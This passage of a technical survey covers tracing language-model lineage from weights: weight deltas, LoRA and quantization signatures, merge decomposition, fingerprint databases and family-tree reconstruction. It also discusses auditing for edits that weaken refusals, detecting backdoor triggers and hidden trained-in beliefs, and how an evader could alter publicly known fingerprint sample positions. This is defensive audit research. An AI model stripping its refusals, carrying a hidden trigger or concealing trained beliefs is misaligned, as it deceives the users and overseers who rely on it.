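The subtraction only makes sense if the two models' matrices line up, so the investigator first has to reverse any reordering by a format converter. Changes in depth are harder to handle. SOLAR-10.7B's maker extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports the different layer counts but no match, because it can't yet identify which layers correspond.

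### What each modification leaves in the weight delta

The length of D relative to the parent is a useful first measurement. The cosines given earlier imply a delta of 4 to 10 per cent of the parent's length for ordinary fine-tunes of LLaMA-7B. For Code Llama, which had far more extra training, the figure is about 79 per cent if parent and child are equally long. Length can therefore distinguish heavy continued pretraining from light fine-tuning, but not fine-tuning from quantization, since the 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B has a delta of about 6 per cent. To tell those two apart, the investigator has to look at the structure of D.

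**LoRA.** The rank-16 LoRA in the earlier example modifies a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. In exact arithmetic, at most 16 of the update's 4,096 singular values are non-zero.

A published model's weights are rounded, so the singular values after the sixteenth are small but not zero. Suppose D is 1 per cent as long as the parent matrix and its length is divided evenly among the 16 directions. Each of the first 16 singular values is then 0.25 per cent of the parent's length. Storing the result in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adds an error of roughly 0.15 per cent, but this error is spread over all 4,096 directions. The error's largest singular value is about 0.005 per cent of the parent's length, so the singular values drop about fiftyfold after the sixteenth.

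Horwitz and colleagues count the singular values above a small threshold in each layer and take the highest count as the rank. Real LoRAs use some directions more than others, and the weakest may be lost in the rounding error, so the count can be too low. A very small update can vanish almost entirely, because a change of less than half a rounding step doesn't alter the stored weight.

If the publisher uploads only the adapter, the investigator has B and A but should still compare their product. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, point out that the factors are not unique. For any invertible matrix G,

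(B G)(G⁻¹ A) = B A

Someone could double B and halve A, for example, and the adapter would work exactly as before. Han and colleagues avoid building the full 4,096 × 4,096 product by first writing B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

B A = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

and the small matrix in the middle, 16 × 16 in this case, has the same non-zero singular values as D.

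**Full fine-tuning and continued pretraining** both change nearly every weight, so the singular values of the delta D decline without a sudden drop. Continued pretraining usually produces a larger delta, but there is no natural boundary between a long fine-tune and a short continued pretraining run. Extra rows in the embedding matrix may indicate continued pretraining in a new language. If D is exactly zero in some matrices, the maker probably froze them.

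**Quantization.** A simple 4-bit format divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as one of 16 evenly spaced values. An unpacked block therefore contains at most 16 distinct values, which an investigator can see without the parent model. If the quantization program rounded every weight to the nearest value, every entry of D lies between −s/2 and s/2, where s is the step between values. Some programs adjust other weights to offset the rounding errors, so a few larger entries don't rule out quantization.

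Bin Adil and Aamir's tool relies on cosines to classify the modification, which causes errors in both directions. It labels a 4-bit copy as a fine-tune, with a note that it may be a quantized copy. It labelled Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune, as a quantized copy because the cosine with its parent was 0.9998 and the two models used different 16-bit formats. They conclude that the tool needs a test based on the delta. The delta's length alone would be enough to classify this model correctly, since a cosine of 0.9998 implies a delta of about 2 per cent, over ten times the error from converting to bfloat16.

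**Pruning.** Exact zeros are rare in trained matrices, so a large share of them suggests pruning. If the zeros fall where the parent's weights were closest to zero, the maker probably pruned by magnitude. When the parent's weights follow a bell curve, removing the half closest to zero produces a delta about 27 per cent as long as the parent. Later training fills in the zeros unless the maker holds them fixed.

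### Edits that weaken refusals

Some publishers alter a chat model so that it refuses fewer requests, and hobbyists call the result "abliterated". Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested whether the model itself shows signs of this. The audit combines two measurements. The first is how far apart the model's activations are for harmful and harmless requests, compared with its parent. The second is the share of the delta's squared length that belongs to its largest singular value:

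E = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

averaged over selected matrices in the middle layers. Altered models tend to show less separation in their activations and a delta concentrated in very few directions.

Hurtado compared 57 altered models with 37 harmless fine-tunes, merges and chat versions. The chance that an altered model scored higher than a harmless one was 0.95 for the combined score, 0.90 for the weight measurement alone and 0.84 for the activation measurement. With the best threshold for this collection, the audit detected 53 of the 57 altered models and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the harmless ones. With thresholds chosen on other model families, it detected 90 per cent and wrongly flagged 11 per cent.

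Edits that strengthen refusals can also concentrate the delta, and the weight measurement can't be used to distinguish them from the edits the audit is meant to flag. The harmless group contained no models with such edits, so false alarms may be more common in practice. The audit also requires a trustworthy copy of the parent. Hurtado recommends reviewing flagged models rather than rejecting them automatically.

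### Taking a merge apart

Bin Adil and Aamir can recover the proportions of a merge from fingerprints alone. Their method, merge decomposition, works because nearly all merging methods produce something close to a weighted sum of the parents' matrices.

A weighted average is exactly such a sum. Task arithmetic is too, because

B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B) = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)B + λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂

and the three weights on the right add up to one. Slerp, or spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between two parents instead of a straight line. For parents with a cosine of 0.99 the arc is almost straight, and at its midpoint each parent has a weight of 0.5013 instead of 0.5.

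Two other popular methods, TIES and DARE, treat each weight separately. TIES uses the parents' changes to choose whether a weight should go up or down, then discards changes in the opposite direction. DARE deletes a random share of each parent's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. Individual weights then differ from the weighted sum, but most of the differences average out over many weights.

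The fingerprints preserve these sums because the tool samples the same positions in every model of the same shape. If y holds the sampled weights of the merged model and x₁, x₂, … those of the candidate parents, then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

and a least-squares regression can estimate the proportions α.

Merge proportions are hard to recover because the candidate models are almost identical. For example, a base with two weights, (1, 1), might have two fine-tunes with deltas (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The fine-tunes are then (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and their cosine is above 0.99. Merging them in proportions 0.6 and 0.4 gives a delta of (0.06, 0.04) and a model of (1.06, 1.04). Badly wrong proportions, such as 1.6 and −0.6, give (1.16, 0.94), which also has a cosine above 0.99 with the merged model. The shared base is so much larger than the deltas that the error barely affects the cosine. Bin Adil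 and Aamir report that an ordinary regression on real samples returned noise for this reason.

Requiring the proportions to add up to one makes it possible to remove the base. If α₁ + α₂ = 1, then

α₁(B + D₁) + α₂(B + D₂) = B + α₁D₁ + α₂D₂

Subtracting B from both the mixture and the merged model leaves only deltas:

(0.06, 0.04) = α₁(0.1, 0) + α₂(0, 0.1)

The first entry gives α₁ = 0.6 and the second α₂ = 0.4. The wrong proportions would give a delta of (0.16, −0.06), which is now easy to reject. In real models, deltas from separate training runs are nearly perpendicular, as they are here, so the regression is stable. If the base isn't available, the tool subtracts one of the candidates instead. If two candidates' deltas correlate above 0.95, the tool warns that it can't reliably divide the weight between them.

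A regression returns proportions for any model, including one that isn't a merge. The tool therefore checks how much better the mixture fits than the best single candidate:

gain = 1 − r(mixture) / r(best single candidate)

Here r is the residual, the part of the model that the fit does not explain. In the example the mixture fits perfectly, so the gain is 1. A merge fine-tuned afterwards scores about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune scores about 0.25 even though it isn't a merge, because a second candidate always improves the fit a little. The tool reports a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30, which leaves a narrow margin on either side.

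Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three models with published histories:

| Model | Documented origin | Fitted proportions | Gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | Slerp of two Mistral fine-tunes, with proportions that vary by layer | 0.644 and 0.356 overall | 0.78 | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | DARE and TIES merge of three models, at 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | 0.219 | Ambiguous |
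| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descendant of Monarch-7B | 1.000 for Monarch-7B, about 0 for two decoys | About 0 | Single parent |

NeuralPipe's maker varied the mix of its two parents by layer, and where one parent dominated the attention matrices, the other dominated the feed-forward matrices. Fitting each layer separately recovered the proportions for both types of matrix, with correlations of 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for feed-forward. The only visible error was in the first feed-forward layer, where the parents were so similar that almost any proportions would fit. The tool also detected that the normalisation vectors didn't follow these proportions, as the maker had mixed them half and half in every layer.

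The tool estimated Monarch's proportions to within 0.011 but didn't confirm that the model was a merge. Two of the parents had deltas with a correlation of 0.987. The maker had also used DARE, which randomly deleted 40 per cent of each parent's changes. If DARE scales up the remaining changes to compensate, the deletions add noise about 82 per cent as long as the original delta, so even the correct mixture fits poorly. Lowering the threshold enough to identify Monarch as a merge would risk labelling ordinary fine-tunes as merges too.

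Withholding the merge verdict for AlphaMonarch was correct because the model descends from a merge but isn't a new merge of the listed candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left Monarch off the list and supplied only older ancestors, the regression gave one grandparent a weight of 0.44, which reflects distant ancestry and not anything the maker did. The low gain again prevented a false verdict, but the proportions alone could easily have misled a reader.

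The results are impressive for a method that uses only small samples of the weights, but there are only three. An investigator also has to know which parent models to try. The tool's ordinary scan flags a possible merge only if a model matches two different families, so it would miss a merge of several Mistral fine-tunes.

For image generators, Chen and colleagues' LineagePrint offers a rougher estimate from outputs alone. If f_u and f_v are the parents' fingerprints and f_q is the merged model's, the merge's position between them is

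t = ⟨f_q − f_u, f_v − f_u⟩ / ‖f_v − f_u‖²

which is 0 at the first parent and 1 at the second. The researchers compare t with the mixing weight the maker used.

### How much can an investigator learn about the training content?

The methods so far identify the type of modification. Finding out what the training text was about requires linking the change in the weights to words or behaviour.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the singular vectors of the delta D that have the largest singular values. For an input a, a fine-tuned layer's output differs from the original by D·a, so these vectors are the directions in which the output changes most. The method keeps 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer. In chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, these directions pointed to training on mathematics, Chinese ideological content, emoji and prompts for the image generator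 Midjourney. The researchers found relevant examples in OLMo's training data, which is public.

The same directions can reveal when a backdoor is being used. In nine test set-ups, Zhong and Raghunathan flagged 93 to 100 per cent of responses to prompts that contained the secret trigger, with false alarms below 1 per cent. However, the method can catch the trigger only once someone enters it, so an investigator can't use it to find out in advance what the trigger is.

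Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations instead. They run parent and child on 10,000 ordinary texts, average the difference in a middle layer's activations over the first five tokens, and translate the result into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", although the texts were unrelated to food. An AI agent that was given this information and could ask both models a few questions identified the general aim of the training for 30 of 33 test models (91 per cent). An agent that could only chat with the models, but could ask ten times as many questions, did so for 39 per cent.

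Most of these test models had trained on a single narrow subject, which makes the task much easier than usual. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Mixing the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text lowered the agents' average grades to 2 out of 5 or less, where a 2 roughly means naming the topic without any details. The method still worked when the researchers compared a model with an earlier ancestor instead of its immediate parent, which is useful in lineage work because model cards often name only the root of the family.

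Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success with mixed data. Their method uses the scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens:

1. Run parent and child on about 1,000 ordinary texts, and look at the first 30 positions in each.
2. At every position, subtract the parent's score for each token from the child's.
3. Record the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and keep the most frequent ones.

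The method needs no internal activations, but the two models must have the same tokenizer. It outperformed Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, up to two unrelated texts for each relevant one. A variant that groups tokens by the contexts in which they rise separated baking from programming in a model trained on both.

Kocher and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs and then to conceal them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One top token was "chocolate", and one of the beliefs was that AI grading systems prefer recipes with chocolate. But Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they interpreted the tokens. An investigator who saw only "chocolate" would know where to start looking but would still have to work out what the model had learned about it.

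In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a modified model describe its own changes. They created 4,760 small LoRAs, each of which made a model talk about a particular topic when a secret code appeared in the prompt, and trained the adapter on all but 100 of them. On those 100, it named the hidden topic with an average score of 4.76 out of 5 for one Qwen model, compared with 1.21 when the researchers simply asked the model. But the adapter worked well only on a narrow task, and scored 1.25 on models trained on news stories. A version trained to report the secret code, which had only three digits, got none of 100 right on any of five models.

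Current general-purpose AI models have a similar weakness. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) asked them to find a poisoned model by reading the weights of small language models as plain text, without running any code. Frontier models could often tell which one was suspicious, but none found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour. Topics thus seem much easier to recover than the conditions that activate a behaviour. Goel and colleagues speculate that this is because discovering a behaviour only requires setting off some version of it, whereas finding the trigger may require working backwards from the model's trigger detector to the input that activates it.

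#### Reading adapters without running them

With enough labelled examples, a classifier can also learn to infer a LoRA adapter's properties directly from its weights. Han and colleagues trained one on adapters for an image generator to recover attributes of the training pictures. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90 for faces and 0.74 for birds. For language-model adapters trained on texts expressing different emotions, the score was only 0.61. A related classifier predicted adapters' accuracy on a science quiz with an average error of about a third of a percentage point. The adapters in each test shared a base model, which makes these tasks easier than analysing an unfamiliar upload.

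*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) shows that such classifiers can fail badly outside their training examples. Paul made 38 adapters for one Llama model. Two of the groups used the same training method and settings but different parts of a dataset of human preferences. A classifier separated these two groups perfectly, but the test set had only five adapters, so this is weak evidence. The classifier could not use the lengths of the deltas, since both groups changed by the same amount after the same number of steps. It separated them by the shapes and directions of the changes.

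Paul then applied a classifier meant to detect adapters that departed from ordinary training. It had been trained on altered adapters made by one method, and it rated every adapter made by another method as more ordinary than any of those. The classifier had learned how the first method changes the weights, and the second method changed them in the opposite way.

#### Detecting removed knowledge

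Unlearning, which is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, tends to leave traces. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers could recognise unlearning from a model's responses and internal activations, even when the prompts were unrelated to the removed content.

Identifying what the maker removed is a separate problem. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that someone can still infer that a maker deliberately removed a piece of knowledge, even if the model fails to produce it. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their monitor on three models that had undergone unlearning with different methods. It flagged between 36 and 95 per cent of queries about the removed topics, depending on the model and the unlearning method.

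### Recipes that look alike

A modification recipe is the full list of changes, with their order and settings. Several recipes can produce similar deltas, and some produce exactly the same one:

| Possible recipes | Why they look alike | What might separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A light fine-tune, or a 4-bit copy | The deltas have similar lengths | Evenly spaced values within blocks |
| One LoRA of rank 32, or two of rank 16 | Both deltas have a rank of at most 32 | A copy of the model between the two steps |
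| A LoRA added at half strength, or a full-strength one averaged with its parent | The weights are identical | Nothing in the weights |
| A long fine-tune, or continued pretraining | They differ only in degree | The range of topics in the training text |
| Training on human text, or on another model's outputs | The training procedure is the same | Comparison with the suspected teacher's outputs |

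Subtracting the wrong model also makes the modification harder to identify. If the investigator mistakes a sibling for the parent and both models have a rank-16 LoRA, the difference between their weights will look like a single rank-32 LoRA.

The order of the steps is often impossible to recover. Adding the same two updates, D₁ and D₂, to a parent P gives P + D₁ + D₂ in either order. In practice, training on law and then medicine will produce different weights from training on medicine and then law. But an investigator who sees only the total change has no examples of either order to compare it with.

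Steps that discard information are easier to place in order. Suppose a weight is 0.73, fine-tuning adds 0.04, and quantization rounds to the nearest tenth. If fine-tuning comes first, the weight becomes 0.77 and is then rounded to 0.8. If quantization comes first, the weight is rounded to 0.7 and then becomes 0.74, which isn't a multiple of a tenth. So if all the weights are on a grid, quantization was probably the last step. Exact zeros suggest that the maker pruned the model after the last ordinary training, or held the zeros fixed during it. Rounding also hides earlier steps, since a weight of 0.8 could have come from anything between 0.75 and 0.85.

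Published intermediate checkpoints can help establish the order in which versions of a model were made. In a family tree of 21 models, Horwitz and colleagues found that the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps separating them. To decide which of two neighbouring models came first, they use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a matrix contains. Kurtosis rose during general pretraining and fell during specialised fine-tuning, so an investigator has to know which kind of training took place before using it to order the models. AI models that read weights directly don't solve this problem yet either. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, OpenAI's Astra recognised two checkpoints as related but could rarely identify which came later.

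### A library of recipe signatures

An investigator could identify recipes more quickly by comparing a new delta with examples from known recipes. A limited search found no public library of such examples, although parts of one exist. Hurtado's registry lists 273 checkpoints, including models with weakened refusals and harmless edits for comparison, but Hurtado had the computing power to analyse only 71 of them fully. *Adapters as Data* (2026) draws on about 65,000 LoRAs for one image generator, each trained on a single synthetic face and labelled with facial attributes, so they cover only one type of modification. Bin Adil and Aamir publish fingerprints and a family tree of 55 models, with the fitted proportions of the merges they decomposed.

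A useful library would store the following for each example:

1. the exact parent and child, identified by file hashes;
2. the full recipe, including the order of steps, the training method, the software version, the number formats and settings such as LoRA rank or merge proportions;
3. the length of the delta in each matrix, and a list of matrices that didn't change;
4. the largest singular values of each delta, and how quickly they decline;
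5. the share of exact zeros and any regular spacing between values;
6. a description of the training data, and the tokens whose scores rose most;
7. how the maintainers know the recipe, for example because they ran it themselves.

Most of this data takes little space. A typical 32-layer model has about 224 large matrices, and storing the top 32 singular values of each as four-byte numbers would take about 29 kilobytes. Producing reliable examples would take far more work. The maintainers would need to run each recipe on several parents, with different data and random seeds, to learn which features belong to the recipe and which vary by chance. They would also need examples of combinations, such as a LoRA followed by a merge and then quantization, because the last step can hide the signs of earlier ones.

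Paul's results suggest that the library should calibrate its comparisons separately for each training method. It should also include a "no known recipe fits" result. Otherwise, it would match a delta made with a new method to the closest known recipe, and an investigator might take the match as evidence of what the maker did.

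## Storing fingerprints and searching them

Suppose the publisher of Orion, the imaginary legal assistant from the template example, uploads the model's weights to the Hub and leaves the base_model field blank. To trace the model, an investigator needs Orion's fingerprint, a collection of fingerprints to compare it with, and a fast way to search that collection.

### Sampling the weights

If Orion has seven billion weights, its files take up about 15 gigabytes. modelDNA, the tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, fingerprints a model of this size in about two minutes and downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes. It works as follows:

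1. Read the header of each safetensors file to locate the matrices.
2. Translate the matrix names into standard roles, such as "attention query", because developers name the same part differently.
3. For each matrix, hash a fixed seed together with the role and the layer number. The result starts a random-number generator, which picks 32 places in a matrix of that size. At each place, take a block of 16,384 consecutive values.
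4. Convert these positions into byte ranges and request only those bytes from the Hub.
5. Compute the signals from the samples and save them.

If a block starts 1,000,000 values into a matrix of 16-bit numbers, the tool downloads the 32,768 bytes that start 2,000,000 bytes into the matrix. The 32 blocks total about a megabyte per matrix, or about 235 megabytes for a typical model with 224 large matrices. The positions don't depend on the weights' values, so the tool can plan the whole download as soon as it has the headers.

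The tool reads GGUF files in much the same way. Their compressed formats pack a fixed number of weights into a fixed number of bytes, so the tool can fetch and unpack only the parts it needs. For the 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, it read 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file.

The saved fingerprint is only about 1.5 megabytes. It contains summaries, such as the standard deviation of each matrix, as well as the short normalisation vectors and some of the sampled values. Bin Adil and Aamir fit merges on about half a million of these values, which is less than 0.01 per cent of a 7-billion-weight model. Their database stores no whole models, but the sampled values are weights, so their statement that it stores no weights is not strictly true.

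All fingerprints have to take weights from the same positions. Suppose a parent has the weights (0.3, −0.5, 0.2, 0.7) and its child has (0.31, −0.49, 0.2, 0.69). The cosine between their first two weights is 0.9997. But if the tool took the first two weights from the parent and the last two from the child, the cosine would be −0.68, and the models would look unrelated.

Changing the seed, the number of blocks or their length would make new fingerprints impossible to compare with the stored ones. Bin Adil and Aamir freeze these constants and give them a version number. An operator who changes one has to fingerprint every reference model again, which can't be done for models that have disappeared from the Hub.

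Because the sampled positions are fixed and public, an evader also knows which values to alter. The sample covers about 3 per cent of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so someone could scramble those values and try to repair the damage with further training. An operator could guard against this by keeping a second sample drawn with a secret seed, although outsiders couldn't then reproduce the result.

### Two stored formats

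Cisco stores its fingerprints as tables in Parquet, a common file format for large datasets. Each model has one file, and each row holds a single number with its label. The example in Cisco's dataset card on Hugging Face is:

| signal | layer | row | col | value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eas_self_sim | (empty) | 3 | 7 | 0.8723 |

This means that anchor tokens 3 and 7 have a similarity of 0.8723 in the model's embedding matrix. The layer field is empty because this signal doesn't vary by layer. To compare two models, the software gathers all the rows for one signal and rebuilds the original matrix or vector.

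This layout makes it easy to add a signal, since a new signal needs new rows but no new columns. The advantage of modelDNA's format is that it keeps sampled weights as well as finished signals, so researchers can use old fingerprints for calculations the designers hadn't planned. For example, Bin Adil and Aamir chose the fixed positions to make models comparable, and only later found that they could also use them to decompose merges.

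In July 2026, modelDNA's database was a 57-megabyte archive covering 37 base models, including some from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Four of the 41 planned models are missing because their publishers offer only an older PyTorch file format that the tool can't read. Cisco launched its database with about 150 base models from more than 45 families, with between 135 million and over 70 billion weights each. Cisco warns on its card that the archive may take up several gigabytes. By 5 August 2026, the catalogue that Chang and colleagues used had 184 models, including 37 of NVIDIA's Nemotron releases.

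Both databases consist mainly of well-known base models, so a search usually identifies the root of a family. If Orion's maker started from an obscure fine-tune of Heron, the search would probably return Heron. A search can find the immediate parent in such cases only if the database also includes derivatives.

### What a full record could contain

Neither format is a complete record of a model's history. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* proposes a machine-readable record with links to the models upstream and downstream of each entry. A derivative's record could reuse most of its parent's details, which saves work and avoids copying errors. The proposal relies on publishers to supply the information, so a fingerprint database would also need fields for what investigators infer. Orion's entry might look like this:

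```
model:             orion-7b
record version:    3 (replaces 2)
date:              2026-12-01

file hashes:       weights    4be1...
                   tokenizer  a07c...
template:          exact hash 77d2..., normalized hash 19ef...
                   closest official template: heron-7b-chat

weight fingerprint:   orion-7b.fp
  method:             modelDNA 1.0, original sampling constants
behavioural profile:  orion-7b.profile
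  method:             250 prompts, top 20 tokens, new conversation

claimed parents:   none
inferred parents:  heron-7b-chat (link: weights)
inferred recipe:   LoRA, rank about 16, added to the weights

evidence:
  weight cosine with heron-7b-chat: 0.998
  typical cosine for unrelated models of this shape: 0.003
  singular values of the delta drop sharply after the 16th
  heron-7b-base also matches (0.996), but the delta has full rank
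  template keeps 9 of heron's 10 lines
```

The entry lists claimed and inferred parents separately, so a user can see whether the publisher named Heron as the parent or an investigator inferred it. It also records why the chat version is a better candidate for the parent than the base version. Both are very similar to Orion, but only the chat version differs from it by a low-rank update.

The method versions matter because a later tool may give a different result. If the operator keeps the old version of the record when adding a new one, anyone who relied on the earlier result can see what changed. The hashes show which files the evidence applies to, since a publisher can replace the weights without changing the repository's name.

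### Searching the database

Orion's configuration rules out most stored models, so only the rest need a detailed comparison. Cisco's scan first sorts models into four size groups, with boundaries at 1, 10 and 40 billion weights. It keeps candidates from the unknown model's group and the groups next to it, and uses hashes for the architecture check described earlier. It then scores the remaining candidates and by default returns up to three that score at least 0.50.

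A size filter this wide would keep a 7-billion-weight model as a candidate parent even for a version pruned to 1.3 billion weights. A stricter filter saves more time but misses more relatives. modelDNA excludes comparisons between models with different numbers of layers, so it can't match SOLAR-10.7B with its shallower parent. A large database should therefore run a quick search first, then try a slower method that can align models of different depths if the quick search finds nothing.

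Short binary codes can make the quick search much faster. Xu and Sheng's 512-bit SimHash codes, which they compute from refusal vectors, would also work on sampled weights. The more alike two models are, the fewer of their bits should differ:

| Relation to the stored model | Cosine | Differing bits out of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune | 0.99 | 23 |
| Heavy continued training, as with Code Llama | 0.69 | 132 |
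| Unrelated | 0 | 256 |

The count has a standard deviation of about 11 for unrelated models. With a cut-off of 190 bits, a search of millions of models would therefore return almost no unrelated ones and would still find a model like Code Llama. Each code takes up 64 bytes, so codes for 2.9 million models would fit in 186 megabytes of memory, and one computer could check them all in well under a second.

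The codes are too coarse to distinguish close relatives. Cosines of 0.99 and 0.995 give averages of 23 and 16 differing bits, and random variation of about 5 bits can hide the difference. The search would find Orion's family, but the operator would then need the full fingerprints to tell Heron's chat version from its base. The codes also require matrices of the same shape. Someone can defeat them by rearranging the weights, so the operator would need a second set of codes computed from a signal that rearrangement doesn't change.

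### Covering the whole Hub

The Hub held about 2.9 million models in July 2026. At modelDNA's rates for a 7-billion-weight model, fingerprinting all of them would take:

- 2.9 million × 1.5 megabytes, or about 4.4 terabytes of storage;
- 2.9 million × 2 minutes, or about 11 years on one machine.

A hundred machines could finish in about 40 days. These figures are rough because many repositories contain exact duplicates, small models or adapters that need less work, while the largest models need more. Afterwards, five machines running continuously could keep up if publishers add 100,000 models a month.

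Comparing every model with every other is much harder, because 2.9 million models form 4.2 trillion pairs. At 1,000 comparisons per second, comparing them all would take 133 years. Comparing each model with Cisco's 184 references would take about six days at the same speed. An operator should therefore sort models into families first, then compare pairs within each family.

Horwitz and colleagues timed the computation on simulated collections of vision models, using a single layer of each model. For 10,000 models, computing all the distances took five minutes on an ordinary processor, and grouping the models into families took another four. If the time grows with the square of the number of models, computing the distances for 2.9 million would take about ten months. The researchers left covering the whole Hub to future work.

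### From distances to a family tree

A list of similar models doesn't show who descends from whom. Horwitz and colleagues' 2024 method, MoTHer, tries to reconstruct the tree. It first groups the models into families by weight distance. Within a family, it gives every possible link from a parent i to a child j a cost:

cost(i → j) = distance(i, j) + λ × penalty(i, j)

The penalty is 1 if kurtosis, the measure of extreme values described earlier, suggests that j came first, and 0 otherwise. λ is 0.3 times the average distance, so the distances can overrule kurtosis when they strongly favour a link. A standard algorithm then finds the tree with the lowest total weight in which every model except the root has exactly one parent.

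The method did well on models the researchers had trained themselves. Among 105 fully fine-tuned vision models from five families, it identified 94 per cent of links correctly, including their direction. It identified every link correctly in a similar collection of LoRA models with varying ranks. In a deeper tree of 121 models, accuracy fell to 79 per cent. However, the researchers gave the method the number of families, which an investigator may not know.

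Real repositories turned out to be much harder. In the *Atlas* paper, Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on three families from the Hub and developed a new method that uses patterns in how people publish models:

- Exact duplicates and quantized copies have no children. Of the quantized models with documented relations, 99.41 per cent have none.
- Parents appear before their children. Upload times agreed with the documented direction in 99.73 per cent of cases, among more than 400,000 relationships.
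- Merges can have several parents. The method takes these from the model card if it lists them.

Another rule separates successive checkpoints of one training run from sibling models trained with slightly different settings. Both groups have very similar weights, but in a single run, checkpoints closer in time are also closer in weights, so the method links each one to its nearest predecessor. This pattern is weak among siblings, so the method chooses the oldest of the close neighbours as the parent.

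The new method handles models in order of upload, and compares only 100 randomly chosen neurons per model to save time. It identified far more parents correctly than MoTHer did:

| Family | Always choose the most popular parent | MoTHer | *Atlas* method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15% | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25% | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 37% | 51% | 85% |

On the Llama family, MoTHer did worse than always naming the most popular parent. The rule about quantized models made the biggest difference there. Without it, the new method's accuracy fell from 80 to 37 per cent, presumably because a quantized copy is almost exactly as close to a fine-tune as the true parent is.

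The method takes the parents of some merges from model cards, so its scores don't come from the weights alone. The answers it is scored against come from unverified base_model fields. Upload times are less reliable in a dispute than in a general survey. For example, a developer may keep a model private until after someone else has released a derivative.

### Which model came first?

A newer method infers the direction of descent from the weights, without using dates. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models with a third member of the same family, called a witness.

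Suppose a base is at (0, 0), one fine-tune at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). The directions from the base to the two fine-tunes are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. From the first fine-tune, the directions to the base, (−1, 0), and to the other fine-tune, (−1, 1), both lead back towards the base, and their cosine is 0.71. Given two models and a witness, the model with the lower cosine between its directions to the other two is probably the parent.

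The rule can fail if the two fine-tunes moved in similar directions. If ρ is the cosine between their deltas, the rule works only when

ρ < (length of the child's delta) / (2 × length of the witness's delta)

With ρ = 0.3, for instance, the child's delta must be more than 0.6 times as long as the witness's. Real deltas are usually close to perpendicular, so most cases easily meet this condition.

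Li and colleagues tested their method on 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness, it identified the parent in 95.3 per cent of parent–child decisions, compared with 74.4 per cent for kurtosis. Averaging over all available witnesses raised the method's accuracy to 99.4 per cent. A variant that compares the main directions of change found the root of all 16 families, while MoTHer found the roots of three.

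Most of the derivatives in this test came directly from their family's base, so the results are weak evidence about long chains of fine-tunes. In a smaller test, the researchers made five chains of three successive fine-tunes and recovered the right order each time. Telling a parent–child pair from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent. The method also can't be used if the database holds only two members of a family.

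Witness comparisons depend only on differences between weights at matching positions, so an operator should be able to estimate them from the samples modelDNA stores, without downloading the models again.

### Missing parents

All of these methods can match a model only to others in the database. When the true parent is absent, the search may return the closest sibling or grandparent instead. In the *Atlas* data, 1,612 of 33,870 models named as parents had disappeared from the Hub. One of them was the original repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, to which 3,038 references still pointed. Horwitz and colleagues restored it to their graph by hand.

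A database can keep a model's fingerprint after the publisher deletes the files, which is a good reason to index popular models soon after release. If nobody fingerprinted a parent model, the operator can add a placeholder to the tree and estimate the parent's weights by averaging those of its children. If n children have perpendicular deltas of the same length d, their average is d/√n from the parent, so the average of nine children is three times closer to the parent than any one child is.

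### Closed models

Closed models pose a different problem, because an outsider can't fingerprint their weights at all. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to recover a tree from probabilities alone. Fine-tuning a model on some text makes it assign that text a higher probability, and its descendants tend to keep part of the increase. For a possible parent f and child m, the researchers therefore measure how the average log-probability changes from f to m on each of several training datasets. If f is the parent, one dataset should show a clear rise and the rest almost no change. If f is the grandparent, two should rise, and if f is actually the child, one should fall. The score is

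s(f → m) = largest rise − max(second-largest change, size of the largest fall)

and an algorithm chooses the tree with the highest total score.

In 25 small trees, this method identified 74 per cent of parents when the researchers used the actual training examples, and 56 per cent when they used other text of the same kind. Choosing at random would have found 17 per cent in most of the trees. Weight distances recovered every link in the same trees, but not its direction. The investigator must also know the root and all the training tasks, and the method assumes that no intermediate model is missing. A service would have to return probabilities for text that the investigator supplies, so the method is of little use for an ordinary chat service.

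For most closed models, a database can store only behavioural profiles. Each profile needs a date and the exact service settings, because the company may replace the model without changing its name.

### Keeping the database current

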